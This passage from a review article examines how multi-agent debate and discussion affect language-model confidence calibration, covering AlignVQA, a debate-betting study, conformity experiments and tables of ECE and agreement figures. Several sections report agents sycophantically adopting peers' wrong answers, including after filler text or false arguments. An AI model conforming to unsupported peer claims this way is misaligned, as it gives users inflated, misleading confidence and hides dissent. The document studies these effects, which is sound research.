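A better test would be easy to run with the prompts. An experimenter could first give the second-stage agents only their stances and original confidence, then add the vote counts, then the arguments, and finally the ratings and fact checks. If the vote counts produced most of the improvement, a formula based on the experts' votes might work just as well.

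Huang and colleagues included a method labeled Collaborative Calibration in their 2026 tests, but it was a single judge told to imagine a deliberation. Across five benchmarks, the judge had a mean ECE of 0.225 and an AUROC of 0.717, compared with 0.238 and 0.706 without that instruction. The result is weak evidence about the original method, because no agents exchanged anything.

### AlignVQA, a version for questions about images

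Pandey, Bardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Refine and Align*, adapted the procedure to visual question answering, in which a model answers questions about a picture. In their system, AlignVQA, four small vision-language models first answer the question, each with a different prompt. Agents running on one of these models, Phi-4, then debate the answers. All confidence scores come from token probabilities, and the group's confidence is the average score of the agents that support the winning answer.

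They tested it on ScienceQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, and on yes-or-no questions from VQA-RAD, a set of radiology images. These are the results before any additional training:

| System | Accuracy, ScienceQA | ECE, ScienceQA | Accuracy, VQA-RAD | ECE, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B alone | 69.7% | 0.302 | 69.0% | 0.295 |
| LLaVA-OneVision alone | 67.2% | 0.335 | 47.0% | 0.232 |
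| Gemma 3 4B alone | 71.0% | 0.398 | 59.4% | 0.375 |
| Phi-4 alone | 76.0% | 0.574 | 58.0% | 0.134 |
| Debate | 72.8% | 0.270 | 65.7% | 0.146 |

The paper's headline improvement on VQA-RAD, a drop in ECE from 0.375 to 0.146, is measured from Gemma's score. Phi-4, which conducts the debate, had a lower ECE on its own but was less accurate.

On ScienceQA, the debate had a lower ECE than any of the four models, but averaging alone might have achieved this. Phi-4 was right 76% of the time, so overconfidence could account for at most 0.24 of its ECE of 0.574, and the rest must come from underconfidence. Qwen's ECE almost equals its error rate, as it would if the model gave nearly every answer 100% confidence. Combining scores that are too low with scores that are too high can cancel much of the error. Pandey and colleagues didn't test a plain vote or average of the first-stage answers, so we can't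 tell from their results how much the debate added.

### Training the agents to be calibrated

Pandey and colleagues also fine-tuned the first-stage models with an added loss, AlignCal. For each question, it is

*p*ᵧ(1 − *p*ₘₐₓ) + (1 − *p*ᵧ)*p*ₘₐₓ

where *p*ₘₐₓ is the probability of the model's top answer and *p*ᵧ is the probability it gives to the correct one. If the model gives a wrong answer 90% and the correct answer 5%, the loss is 0.86. If it gives the correct answer 90%, the loss is 0.18.

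The loss approximates the average distance between confidence and outcome (1 if correct, 0 if not). This distance is an upper bound on ECE, but perfect calibration doesn't minimize it. In the paper's example, a classifier gives 90% confidence for each of five patients and is right about three, so the average distance is 0.42. Lowering its confidence to 60% would bring ECE to zero but increase the distance to 0.48, while raising it to 100% would reduce the distance to 0.40.

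AlignCal therefore needs another loss to balance it. Pandey and colleagues combine it with focal loss, which gives less weight to training examples the model already answers correctly with high confidence. In tests with Gemma on VQA-RAD, ECE rose from 0.137 to 0.197 when AlignCal's weight was increased from 2 to 4.

The fine-tuned models make it possible to compare debate with single models that have had the same kind of training:

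| System | ECE, ScienceQA | ECE, VQA-RAD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma alone, focal loss | 0.232 | 0.178 |
| Gemma alone, focal loss and AlignCal | 0.058 | 0.137 |
| LLaVA alone, focal loss and AlignCal | 0.068 | 0.093 |
| Debate, focal loss | 0.180 | 0.073 |
| Debate, focal loss and AlignCal | 0.055 | 0.098 |

On each dataset, the best single model with AlignCal had an ECE within 0.005 of that of the debate with AlignCal. Training therefore seems to account for nearly all of the low ECE. In the debates, AlignCal greatly improved ECE on ScienceQA but made it slightly worse on VQA-RAD.

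Recalibration did even better on VQA-RAD, where Dirichlet calibration lowered the ECE of the original debate from 0.146 to 0.041 without retraining the agents. The method needs probabilities for every option, which weren't available for ScienceQA.

Additional rounds of discussion worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.146 to 0.188, so Pandey and colleagues kept a single round. Even then, the debate stage took about 34 of the 40 seconds the system spent on each VQA-RAD question.

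The appendix also reports an ECE of 0.0964 after removing one of four agents, as evidence for the strength of debate. But all three calibration figures in that row are identical to those reported elsewhere for a single LLaVA model fine-tuned with focal loss, so the row may be a copying error.

All of the paper's calibration measures compare confidence with accuracy within bins. It reports neither Brier scores nor AUROC, so it gives no direct evidence that debate made confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

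## Opposing debaters who both grow surer of winning

Collaborative Calibration gave its agents stances to defend but then let them vote for any answer. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) kept debaters on their assigned sides to the end and asked each one how likely it was to win. Only one side can win, so the two probabilities should add up to about 100%. In debates between different models, their sum averaged 167% by the last speech.

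### The debates

The ten models debated six policy motions from a schools' debating championship. These models included OpenAI's o3-mini, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which newer models have since replaced. Prasad and Nguyen reworded the motions to give each side an explicit burden of proof.

Each debate had three rounds. Both sides wrote their opening speeches without seeing each other's. In the rebuttals they had to quote a claim before answering it, and in the final speeches they weighed the arguments on both sides. After each speech, the model placed a bet from 0 to 100 on its chance of winning and explained the bet in a private note.

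Prasad and Nguyen ran 60 debates in each of four conditions. In three of them, each model debated a copy of itself:

| Condition | Opening bet | Rebuttal bet | Closing bet | Both sides end above 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different models | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% | 61.7% |
| Copies, told the opponent is equally capable | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% | 35.0% |
| Copies, told the chance of winning is exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% | 0% |
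| Copies, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% | 33.3% |

Confidence rose by 10 to 11 points in every condition except the one with stated odds, so it made little difference whether the opponent was a copy. But Gemini 2.0 Flash, which had the lowest opening bets, did not become more confident against other models.

People overestimate their chances of winning too. Prasad and Nguyen cite a 2007 study by Meer and Van Wesep in which college debaters gave themselves a 65% chance on average. But the standard deviation of the students' estimates was 35 points, compared with about 8 for the models' opening bets against other models. The models' bets varied so little that they could hardly have distinguished the debates the models would win from those they would lose.

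### Overconfidence without an answer key

If every debate has one winner, half of all debaters win. Their average confidence should therefore be 50%, even if some models are much stronger or one side of a motion is easier to defend. The closing average of 83.3% was 33 points too high, regardless of who won each debate.

The 50% applies only to the average across debaters. A panel of AI judges decided the debates between different models, and the side opposing the motion won 71.7% of them. With hindsight, a debater that knew only its side should have said 72% when opposing and 28% when proposing. That would have given a Brier score of 0.20, compared with 0.25 for always saying 50% and 0.36 for always saying 83.3%.

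Prasad and Nguyen go too far in calling it logically impossible for both sides to be above 75%, because the debaters had different information when they bet. Suppose each speech is equally likely to be strong or weak, a strong speech always beats a weak one, and a coin toss decides between two speeches of the same strength. A debater that has written a strong speech but hasn't seen its opponent's should give itself a 75% chance of winning. In a quarter of debates both speeches are strong, so both debaters are at 75% and neither has made a mistake. In another quarter both speeches are weak, and both debaters are at 25%.

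But good calibration limits how often both debaters can end above 75%. In the debates between different models, both did in 37 of 60. Those 37 debates contain 74 bets above 75% and only 37 wins. Even if each of the other 23 debates had one debater above 75%, and that debater won, there would be 60 wins from 97 bets, or 62%, while calibrated debaters would win more than 75% of such bets. By the same reasoning, calibrated debaters could both be at 75% in up to a third of debates. Two of the copy conditions, at 35.0% and 33.3%, are close to this limit, so their average bets are much better evidence of overconfidence.

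Whether the debaters' confidence is coherent also depends on whether they count as one agent. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) describes a theorem by Bruno de Finetti, which holds that a set of probabilities is coherent exactly when no combination of bets against it guarantees a profit. Suppose each debater pays 83 cents for a ticket worth $1 if that debater wins. The seller collects $1.66 and pays out $1 whoever wins, so the seller is sure to profit from the pair. But a debater that gives itself 83% and its opponent 17% is coherent on its own.

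Andrews would test coherence within a single role, since it isn't clear that a model's probabilities should agree across roles, and two copies of one model arguing opposite sides are in different roles. *Latent Coherence* (2026), which tests whether a model's answers to related questions agree with one another, also treats coherence and calibration as separate properties. The zero-sum check is best understood as a test of average calibration across both sides.

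The check can't measure discrimination, meaning whether winners were more confident than losers. If winners averaged 95% and losers 71.6%, the overall average would still be 83.3%, but the bets would be quite informative. Finding out whether confidence rose more for winners than for losers requires the verdicts, which Prasad and Nguyen collected only for the debates between different models. Even then, the result would show only how well debaters predicted the AI judges' decisions.

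### Winning is not the same as being right

A debater can think a motion is wrong and still expect to win by defending it well. Its confidence in winning could therefore rise while its belief about the motion stayed the same.

The side a model has to defend may affect its chances of winning. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) reports that models argued more persuasively for positions that matched their prior beliefs, but tended to choose the judge's side when the judge's beliefs conflicted with their own. Prasad and Nguyen's debaters could not choose their sides, so a well-calibrated debater should sometimes have expected from the start to lose.

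Having a side to defend can also distort how someone judges the evidence. *Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (2025) summarizes research in which legal professionals found evidence more credible when it supported the interests they represented. A similar bias would explain why both debaters grew more confident of winning the same debate. But confidence can rise without good reason even when no one is assigned a side, since *The Cost of Consensus* finds inflated confidence in question-answering teams too.

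Another difficulty is that a sensible bet isn't the same as a probability. Prasad and Nguyen asked models to think of their bets as dollar amounts. At even odds, someone who wants the highest expected winnings should stake everything with a 51% chance of winning and nothing with a 49% chance. Models don't reliably bet in line with their beliefs either. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (2025) found that when models were offered bets on future events at market odds, their bets often contradicted the confidence they had already stated.

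Still, these debaters seem to have treated the bet as a probability. When o3-mini was told that its chance was exactly 50%, it opened with a bet of 50 every time. The private notes also mostly match the bets. Fewer than about half of the notes included a number, but among those that did, the bet was out of line with that number in only 9.4% of cases in debates between different models and 20.4% when bets were public. These mismatches are too rare to account for an average excess of 33 points.

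### Every bet followed the debater's own speech

A model placed each bet after giving a speech that its opponent had not yet answered. At the opening bet, it had seen only its own speech. At the rebuttal bet, it had seen two of its own speeches and one of its opponent's, and at the closing bet, three of its own and two of its opponent's.

A rational debater would allow for this by assuming that its opponent was writing an equally good speech, which these models evidently didn't do. But the timing of the bets makes it hard to tell what raised their confidence. Prasad and Nguyen attribute the rise to a failure to respond to counterarguments, yet confidence may have fallen each time a model read its opponent's speech and then risen by more as it wrote a reply. Bets placed before and after each step would show whether this happened. A last bet after both final speeches would show what debaters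 believed once they had read everything.

An unanswered argument may strongly affect a judge's confidence. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), a single judge's confidence rose from 57% to 73% when the judge heard from one adviser with no opponent, although accuracy fell.

Models can also become overconfident about their own work without an opponent. Carnegie Mellon University's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* describes a study in which people who had overestimated their performance lowered their estimates after the task, while language models, if anything, became more overconfident. The finding resembles the ownership bias that Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues measured.

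*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) asked AI agents to estimate their chance of completing a task before, during and after the work. Some agents predicted a 77% success rate but succeeded 22% of the time. Estimates made beforehand tended to distinguish successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, even though the agents had less information, but the difference wasn't always significant. Asking the agents to look for bugs gave the best calibration.

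The debate experiment therefore needs a version of the self-reflection control. A model could write three speeches for its side, betting after each, without seeing an opponent's speeches. If its bets still rose by about 10 points, the exchange of arguments would have contributed little to the rise seen in the debates. A rise of 20 points would suggest that reading the other side moderates confidence, an effect the published averages don't show.

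### Telling debaters that the odds are even

In the ordinary copy debates, the prompt described the opponent as equally capable, which implies an average chance of winning of 50%. Only some models started close to that. DeepSeek's chat model opened at 55% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 56%, while a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 opened at 77%.

One sentence stating the 50% outright lowered the average opening bet from 64.1% to 50.0% and the excess at the end of the debate from 25 points to 7. The rise during the debate shrank less, from 11.1 points to 7.1. Most of the remaining rise came between the opening and the rebuttal, and the final increase of 1.3 points wasn't statistically significant.

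The opening average makes the models look better calibrated than they were, because errors in opposite directions partly canceled out. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 36% in its opening bets and Qwen-Max 43%, and both models' bets varied widely from debate to debate. The other eight models averaged almost 53%.

Models may also have simply repeated the number in the prompt. An experimenter could test for this anchoring by telling some debaters that their chance was 30% and others 70%. If their bets followed these false numbers just as closely, the correction would be little evidence that the models had understood the contest. If the opposing side has the same advantage between copies as it had between different models, 50% is also the wrong probability for nearly every individual debater.

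It is less clear whether models in the public condition were told they had a 50% chance. The prompt printed in the appendix includes that sentence, but the results tables label the condition as lacking it. The opening average of 63.5% is almost the same as in the ordinary copy debates, which suggests that the tables are right. If the models did receive the printed prompt, stating the odds had almost no effect once the bets were public.

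The results with public bets weaken the argument that private information justified each debater's confidence. In 1976, the economist Robert Aumann proved that two rational agents who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly continue to disagree about a probability. A debater that claims a 70% chance of winning and sees its opponent claim the same should suspect that at least one of them is mistaken. Yet average confidence rose by 10.7 points when the bets were public, about as much as when they were private. The debaters might have bluffed in public, but they had no reason to bluff in private, and their private bets were no lower.

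### Newer models

Nobody seems to have repeated these debates with models released in 2026. In the closest recent experiment, *Confident at the moment of action* (Joshi, 2026), models played a version of chess in which each player can secretly transfer royal status from the king to another piece. A player wins by capturing the opponent's royal piece. On every turn, the model chose a move and gave probabilities for where the opponent's royal piece was.

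Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite captured 62 pieces that it thought more than 50% likely to be the royal one, and only one of them was. This may be partly because easily captured pieces are seldom the royal one, but a well-calibrated player would allow for that. Joshi also points out that a model can hold such mistaken beliefs and still win. The experiment shows that at least one 2026 model is still severely overconfident against an opponent, but it doesn't test whether arguing makes a model surer of winning.

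### What carries over to cooperative discussion

The 10-point rise among debaters was in their estimated chance of winning, whereas agents in a cooperative discussion rate their current answers. The rise therefore doesn't show how much cooperative discussion inflates confidence. It is more relevant to systems that assign agents answers to defend and collect their confidence ratings while they are still defending them.

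The closest comparison is *CRAwDAD*, whose pairs of models defended answers they had chosen themselves. Neither model's confidence ever fell below 60%, and the models were more likely to concede when their opponent stated higher confidence. If writing an argument makes an agent surer, the added confidence could help a wrong answer spread through a group. However, these models were prompted to be confident, so the experiment can't show how much of their confidence came from debating.

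The zero-sum check works in cooperative discussions whenever agents support incompatible answers. If one agent is 90% confident in its answer and another is 80% confident in an incompatible one, at most one of them is right. Over many such disagreements, average confidence would be 85% and accuracy at most 50%, so the agents would be overconfident by at least 35 points. A researcher could track this minimum overconfidence from round to round without an answer key.

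The check no longer applies once the agents agree. Two agents that are both 95% sure of the same answer may both be right or both wrong. A group that converges on a shared misconception would therefore pass, even if its confidence rose throughout the discussion.

Stating the odds also has an equivalent in cooperative deliberation, which is to tell agents how often models like them are right on similar questions. Someone would have to measure that accuracy first, and telling them, like any uniform correction, wouldn't help identify the wrong answers.

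An experiment with assigned sides on factual questions could connect the two settings. After each speech, every debater would estimate its chance of winning and the probability that its assigned answer is correct. If only the first estimate rose, the debaters would have become surer of their performance but not of the facts. If both estimates rose, and rose as much for wrong answers as for right ones, arguing for an answer would also have inflated confidence that it is true.

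## Teams of identical models compared with models that only reconsider

Prasad and Nguyen's debates had no self-reflection control, but two 2026 experiments on cooperative teams did. In both, models revised many answers just because they were asked to reconsider. Only one of the experiments also measured confidence after the discussion. It found that confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well after debate than after solitary reconsideration, but that reading text about unrelated problems weakened this distinction about as much as debate did.

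### Ten copies over three rounds

*The Cost of Consensus* tested teams of ten copies of one small open model, either Qwen2.5-7B, Ministral-3-8B or Llama-3.1-8B. The teams answered difficult multiple-choice questions on subjects such as college physics and accounting (MMLU-Hard) and school math problems with unusually large numbers (GSM-Hard). Qwen worked on 1,017 of the math problems. Every other combination of model and test had 100 questions, and the researchers ran each one three times.

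Each agent first gave a short rationale, an answer and a confidence score from 0 to 100. In the second and third rounds, it received the other nine agents' answers, confidence scores and shortened rationales, with the most confident agent first, and could keep or change its answer. The most common final answer became the team's answer.

The self-reflection control, here called self-correction, used the same kind of revision prompt. A third condition, the noise control, gave agents rationales written for unrelated problems. This tested whether extra text in the prompt is enough to change answers and confidence. The noise control is imperfect because the unrelated rationales were coherent and might have contained useful arithmetic.

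The table shows mean confidence on right answers minus mean confidence on wrong ones after the last round, in percentage points:

| Model and test | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 1.4 | 4.2 | 0.7 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 0.5 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 1.5 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 2.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 1.9 | 5.9 | 2.7 |
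| Llama, GSM-Hard | 7.4 | 9.3 | 7.4 |

The gap was narrower after debate than after self-correction in all six rows. The individual differences have no error bars, but all six are unlikely to favor debate by chance.

The researchers blame sycophancy, the tendency of agents to go along with their peers, which they think raises confidence whether or not the answer is correct. The last column doesn't fit this explanation well. Agents that read about unrelated problems had no peer answer to agree with, yet their gap was narrower than the debaters' in three of the six rows and the same in a fourth, and their average confidence was higher than the debaters' in five.

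Anchoring might explain both results. If the unrelated rationales came with confidence scores, as the peers' did, agents in both conditions read nine numbers near 100 just before stating their own confidence. Hiding those numbers from some teams would be a simple test of this.

The rise in confidence wasn't uniform, either. The published averages are enough to work out confidence on right and wrong answers separately. On MMLU-Hard, Qwen's mean confidence in its right answers was 95.1 after self-correction and 95.7 after debate, while its confidence in wrong answers was 90.9 and 94.3. Ministral's confidence in its right answers was 99.1 in both cases, but its confidence in wrong answers was 96.6 after self-correction and 98.6 after debate. Llama was less confident after debate than after self-correction, by about two points on right answers and half a point on wrong ones.

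Qwen's and Ministral's confidence in their right answers had almost no room to rise. In the first round, before any exchange, 95.6% of Ministral's scores were exactly 100, as were 81.8% of Qwen's and 78.5% of Llama's. If 40% of Ministral's answers were wrong and every score below 100 belonged to a wrong answer, its AUROC would still be only about 0.56. The differences in the table therefore depend on a small number of scores below 100, and none of these models' initial confidence was much help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

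It is also unclear whether debate made discrimination worse than it was at the start. The first-round gaps were 1.6 points for Qwen, 4.6 for Ministral and 1.7 for Llama, though the paper doesn't specify which test they come from. Compared with those figures, the gap after debate was about the same or wider for Qwen and Llama, and smaller only for Ministral. Self-correction may have improved discrimination in a way that debate didn't.

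Most of this would not have shown up in a calibration measure. Overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus individual accuracy, was smaller after debate than after self-correction in three of the six rows. On GSM-Hard, Llama's overconfidence was 52.4 points after debate, compared with 56.0 after self-correction. It was smaller even though Llama's mean confidence was a point higher, because more of its individual answers were right.

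### Agreement as a measure of confidence

When every agent says 100, the share of agents behind the winning answer may be a more useful signal. *The Cost of Consensus* reports this share and the team's accuracy, so the two can stand in for confidence and frequency. The next table subtracts accuracy from average agreement:

| Model and test | Debate | Self-correction | Unrelated text |
|---|---|---|---|
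| Qwen, MMLU-Hard | 29.4 | 15.0 | 15.5 |
| Ministral, MMLU-Hard | 21.5 | 18.8 | 15.9 |
| Llama, MMLU-Hard | 34.6 | 16.3 | 18.4 |
| Qwen, GSM-Hard | 24.7 | 12.0 | 8.2 |
| Ministral, GSM-Hard | 21.6 | 6.9 | 17.4 |
| Llama, GSM-Hard | 28.3 | 5.5 | −0.2 |

Debate usually produced more agreement than either control, self-correction or unrelated text. After debate, 90.1% of Qwen agents backed the winning answer on MMLU-Hard, but that answer was right only 60.7% of the time. After self-correction, 81.7% backed the winning answer, which was right 66.7% of the time. Unrelated text mostly left agreement near the self-correction level, so the extra agreement after debate must come largely from reading peers' answers to the same question. On math, however, debate lowered both agreement and accuracy for Ministral.

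Agreement also rose with the number of peers each agent could see. Among Qwen agents on MMLU-Hard, it went from 81.6% with two visible peers to 90.1% with nine, but accuracy was 60.7% in both cases, so the increase only widened the gap between agreement and accuracy.

The loss of independence also made voting less accurate. On GSM-Hard, individual Qwen agents were slightly more accurate after debate (56.1%) than after self-correction (54.0%). But voting raised accuracy by only 2.7 points after debate, to 58.8%, compared with 7.0 points after self-correction, to 61.0%. Debate also removed dissent that might have warned a user. On MMLU-Hard, at least one of the ten Qwen agents had the right answer on 87.7% of questions after self-correction, but on only 74.3% after debate.

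These averages over all questions show that agreement became less well calibrated, but not whether it was still higher on the questions the team got right. Checking that would require results for each question.

### How many changes need a peer

The researchers also report a "modal sycophancy rate" of up to 85.5%. This may overstate conformity, because the rate seems to count every agent whose final answer matches the most common peer answer, including agents that held that answer from the start. In a test of a reasoning model, the rate was 94% to 97%, although only 2% to 6% of agents changed their answer in any round.

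*Not All Flips Are Conformity* uses a stricter definition. Five copies of GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions and disagreed on 1,048 of them. The researchers followed up 1,040 of these, which gave them 5,200 pairs of an agent and a question. Starting from the same first answer, each agent then answered again in three separate calls:

- In self-reflection, it saw its previous answer and a request to reconsider.
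- In the stance-only condition, it also saw the answers of the other four agents.
- In the full-reasoning condition, it saw their reasoning too.

With no peer present, 37% of the pairs changed. Of the 3,277 that were stable, 960 (29.3%) adopted a peer's answer after seeing only stances, which the researchers call strict conformity. A simple before-and-after comparison would have put the effect of peers at 46.9%. More than half of those changes also occurred in self-reflection, though not always to the same answer.

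Even 29.3% may be too high. When the researchers gave GPT-4o the same first-round prompts three times, on another set of difficult questions, 22.4% of the pairs of answers differed. An agent whose answers vary this much can keep its answer in one call and change it in the next by chance, and some of these changes will happen to match a peer's answer. The definition can also miss conformity, since it excludes every agent that changed its answer in self-reflection.

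The wording of the control prompt also affects the results. GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when asked to "answer this question again" and 16.7% when asked to "reconsider" it. A study that used the first wording for its control and the second for its debate would mistakenly attribute this difference to peers. Studies of confidence could make the same mistake, because a request to reconsider might lower confidence by implying that something is wrong.

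### Corrections and new errors

Peers led agents toward right answers slightly more often than away from them:

| Kind of change | Corrections | New errors | From one wrong answer to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed in self-reflection | 727 | 452 | 744 |
| Strict conformity | 349 | 295 | 316 |
| Changed only with peers' reasoning | 146 | 166 | 175 |

Changes made through self-reflection produced a net gain of 275 right answers and strict conformity a net gain of 54, while changes that required reasoning produced a net loss of 20. The comparison is slightly biased against peer influence, because the self-reflection count includes all the agents whose answers were easiest to change.

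The group's decisions gained nothing from the exchange:

| Condition | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority vote, all questions | Tokens per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers | 36.9% | 76.22% | 3,500 |
| Self-reflection | 42.2% | 77.35% | 4,469 |
| Stances only | 44.5% | 77.18% | 4,522 |
| Full reasoning | 45.9% | 77.35% | 7,019 |

Compared with self-reflection, full reasoning corrected 107 majority answers, made another 107 wrong, and used 57% more tokens. Individual agents improved by nearly four points on the disputed questions, but as with the Qwen teams, the majority vote did not improve.

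An agent's confidence should depend on more than how many peers agree with it, and there is some evidence that these agents' answers did. The researchers compared right and wrong agents that had equal peer support. When they saw only their peers' stances, stable agents abandoned a right answer for a peer's wrong one 24.4% of the time and a wrong answer for an available right one 33.1% of the time, so they could tell good answers from bad ones to some extent. Adding the peers' reasoning raised the rates to 32.1% and 40.4%, but the difference between them stayed between eight and nine points.

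Peer support still affected whether agents kept their answers far more than correctness did. A stable agent with the right answer switched to a wrong one 6% of the time when three of its four peers agreed with it, and 68% of the time when none did. Nearly half of the stable agents with wrong answers had no peer with the right one, so conforming couldn't have corrected them.

Text with no substance also swayed GPT-4o. In 500 cases chosen because the model seemed easy to mislead on them, it adopted a single peer's bare wrong answer 64.4% of the time. Adding about 130 tokens of generic filler, which praised the answer as reasonable and consistent without addressing the question, raised this to 78.2%, and a plausible but false argument raised it to 87.0%. In a second version of the experiment with different materials, the filler added only two percentage points. The filler may work for the same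 reason that unrelated rationales narrowed the confidence gap in the Qwen teams, but nobody has tested the two together.

Telling agents to resist their peers had no detectable effect on accuracy. The researchers predicted which agents would follow others and warned the fifth most likely to do so not to change their answer merely because others disagreed. In that group, harmful changes fell by 1.4 points and helpful ones by 2.1. The warning reduced trust in peers whether or not they were right, just as uniform deflation lowers confidence whether or not an answer is correct.

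*Not All Flips Are Conformity* reports confidence only for first answers, so how it changed afterward is mostly unknown. Those first scores barely predicted which agents would conform. On the disputed questions, agents that later conformed had an average initial confidence of 96.7, compared with 97.4 for those that kept their answers. Token probabilities separated the two groups slightly better, at 85.8% and 88.6%. The prompts asked for confidence again in all three conditions, so the unpublished scores could show whether peers made confidence more informative than reconsidering alone did.

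### Confidence over longer discussions

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) tracked confidence through discussions of up to five rounds. Their 7,300 runs covered medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects, and most teams had three to seven agents. Many teams mixed different models, so the results aren't only about identical models.

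From the first round to the last, average confidence rose by 5.5 points, to 93.1, in discussions that ended with a right answer and by 10.5 points, to 89.3, in those that ended with a wrong one. Subtracting the gains gives starting averages of about 87.6 and 78.8, so the gap between successful and failed discussions shrank from about 8.8 points to 3.8.

Pitre and colleagues conclude that nobody should rely on the agents' stated confidence. Their averages show inflation, but less clearly a loss of discrimination. Average confidence rose from 87.6 to 93.1 in successful discussions and from 78.8 to 89.3 in failed ones. Halving every score's distance from 100 would have produced nearly the same final averages, 93.8 and 89.4, without changing AUROC. The scores may therefore have been nearly as good for ranking answers at the end as at the beginning. This rescaling doesn't fit Qwen on MMLU-Hard,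 where debate, compared with self-correction, cut the distance from 100 by more than a third on wrong answers and by about an eighth on right ones.

Discussions that ended in the first round, where confidence could not change, could also explain part of the gap between 5.5 and 10.5. They made up 39% of the runs with right outcomes and 11% of those with wrong ones. If the averages include them, confidence in the remaining discussions rose by about 9.1 points for right outcomes and 11.7 for wrong ones, which narrows the gap from 5 points to about 2.6.

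Agents that switched answers also became more confident, by 10.6 points in discussions that ended with the right answer and 7.4 points in those that ended with a wrong one. This is the only comparison in which confidence rose more when the final answer was right. However, the ratings before and after a switch refer to different answers.

Going by the published shares, about a third of the groups whose initial majority was wrong reached the right answer after discussion, while only about a tenth of those with a right majority lost it. But some teams had retrieval tools or a supervisor, and no condition had agents reconsider alone. GPT-4o's majority vote also improved under self-reflection, so discussion may account for less of the correction than it seems to. The share of runs in which a right minority prevailed over a wrong majority fell from 7.9% with three agents to 2.5% with seven.

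### Conformity on harder questions

Conformity matters most for confidence if models conform mainly where errors are common. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) tested twelve open models on nine kinds of task, from comparing line lengths to logical deduction. Before answering, each model saw seven scripted participants give the same wrong answer. The researchers counted only questions that the model had already solved alone, and did not ask for confidence ratings.

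On average, the models gave up a right answer for the wrong one 13.3% of the time. Solomon Asch's human participants did so on about 32% of trials in the classic version of the line task. For each model, the researchers ranked the tasks' difficulty by how badly the other eleven models did on them. Models tended to conform more on harder tasks, with an average rank correlation of 0.48.

Deferring to others on hard questions can be sensible for an agent that is unsure, but copies of one model share its misconceptions. If they also defer most on hard questions, agreement will rise most where the group is most likely to be wrong, and so will differ less between right and wrong answers. Experiments with scripted peers that are always wrong can't confirm this, because they leave out the hard questions on which following the group would have helped.

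Lucky guesses may account for some of the correlation. The highest conformity rates came from model and task combinations where the model typically solved about 48.5% of the questions alone. If a model picks at random from four options when it doesn't know the answer, roughly a third of its right answers at that accuracy are guesses, and it gives up very little by abandoning one.

Reasoning before answering cut average conformity from 13.3% to 6.7%, though conformity remained highest on the hardest tasks. Without reasoning, a model conformed 16.4% of the time when told the majority belonged to its own family, compared with 6.9% when told the majority were GPT models. Identical agents that know they are identical may therefore be especially prone to false agreement.

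### Larger and newer models

Larger models conformed less in Soffer and colleagues' tests. Without reasoning, models with at least 27 billion parameters conformed 7.1% of the time, and the two smallest models conformed 27.8% of the time. When one of the seven peers gave the correct answer, conformity fell slightly in the large models and rose slightly in the small ones. The larger models also solved more of the tasks, so their resistance probably reflects knowing the answer more than a general tendency to resist peers.

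Weaker models also lose more accuracy in debate. *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) compared the accuracy of majority votes before and after debate for ten teams on three tests, and accuracy fell in 21 of the 30 cases. For a team of three copies of GPT-4o-mini, it changed by less than a percentage point on every test. For a team of one Llama-3.1-8B and two Mistral-7B agents, it fell from 40% to 28% on general-knowledge questions.

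But false agreement can persist in larger models. *The Cost of Consensus* repeated the debate on 100 GSM-Hard problems with Qwen2.5-32B, more than four times as large as the main Qwen model. After debate, 96.5% of agents agreed and 58.6% of the team's answers were right. After self-correction, the figures were 79.3% and 63.0%. Agreement exceeded accuracy by 38 points after debate, more than in any team of smaller models, and no team changed its answer after the second round.

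Ten copies of a reasoning model, Qwen3-8B in its thinking mode, did better, reaching 90% on MMLU-Hard after debate and 87% after self-correction. On the math problems, debate scored slightly lower than self-correction, at 72.0% against 73.6%. With 100 questions per test, neither difference is large enough to mean much. Agreement among the copies was about 98% on both tests, which is fairly close to the team's 90% accuracy on MMLU-Hard but far above its 72% on the math problems.

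Newer models also differ in how steady their answers are without peers, which affects how much peers can influence them. Five copies of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model, disagreed on only 141 of the 4,900 MMLU-Pro questions, and self-reflection changed only 12% of the agents' answers to those questions. For Qwen3-Plus, self-reflection changed 74% of such answers, but seeing peers' stances changed only 48%, so the peers made it more stable. Both models sometimes conformed to their peers, with corrections and new errors nearly equal, at 40 to 39 for DeepSeek and 39 to 37 for Qwen.

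The results for stated confidence are the hardest to extend to current models. The effects in the ten-copy teams were a few points and came from models that nearly always gave their confidence as 100. Claude Opus 5.5 rarely gave 100 in the satellite-data tests, and it was clearly more confident when it was right than when it was wrong. In a team of ten copies of a model like that, confidence would have room to rise or fall, and deliberation could shrink a much larger gap between confidence in right and wrong answers.

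## Attachment to a first answer and overreaction to criticism

In the second round of a discussion, an agent's prompt usually contains both its own earlier answer and its peers' answers, so either could change its confidence. *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* separates the two effects. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, could do this because a language model, unlike a person, has no memory of its earlier choice unless the prompt includes it.

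### Showing or hiding the first answer

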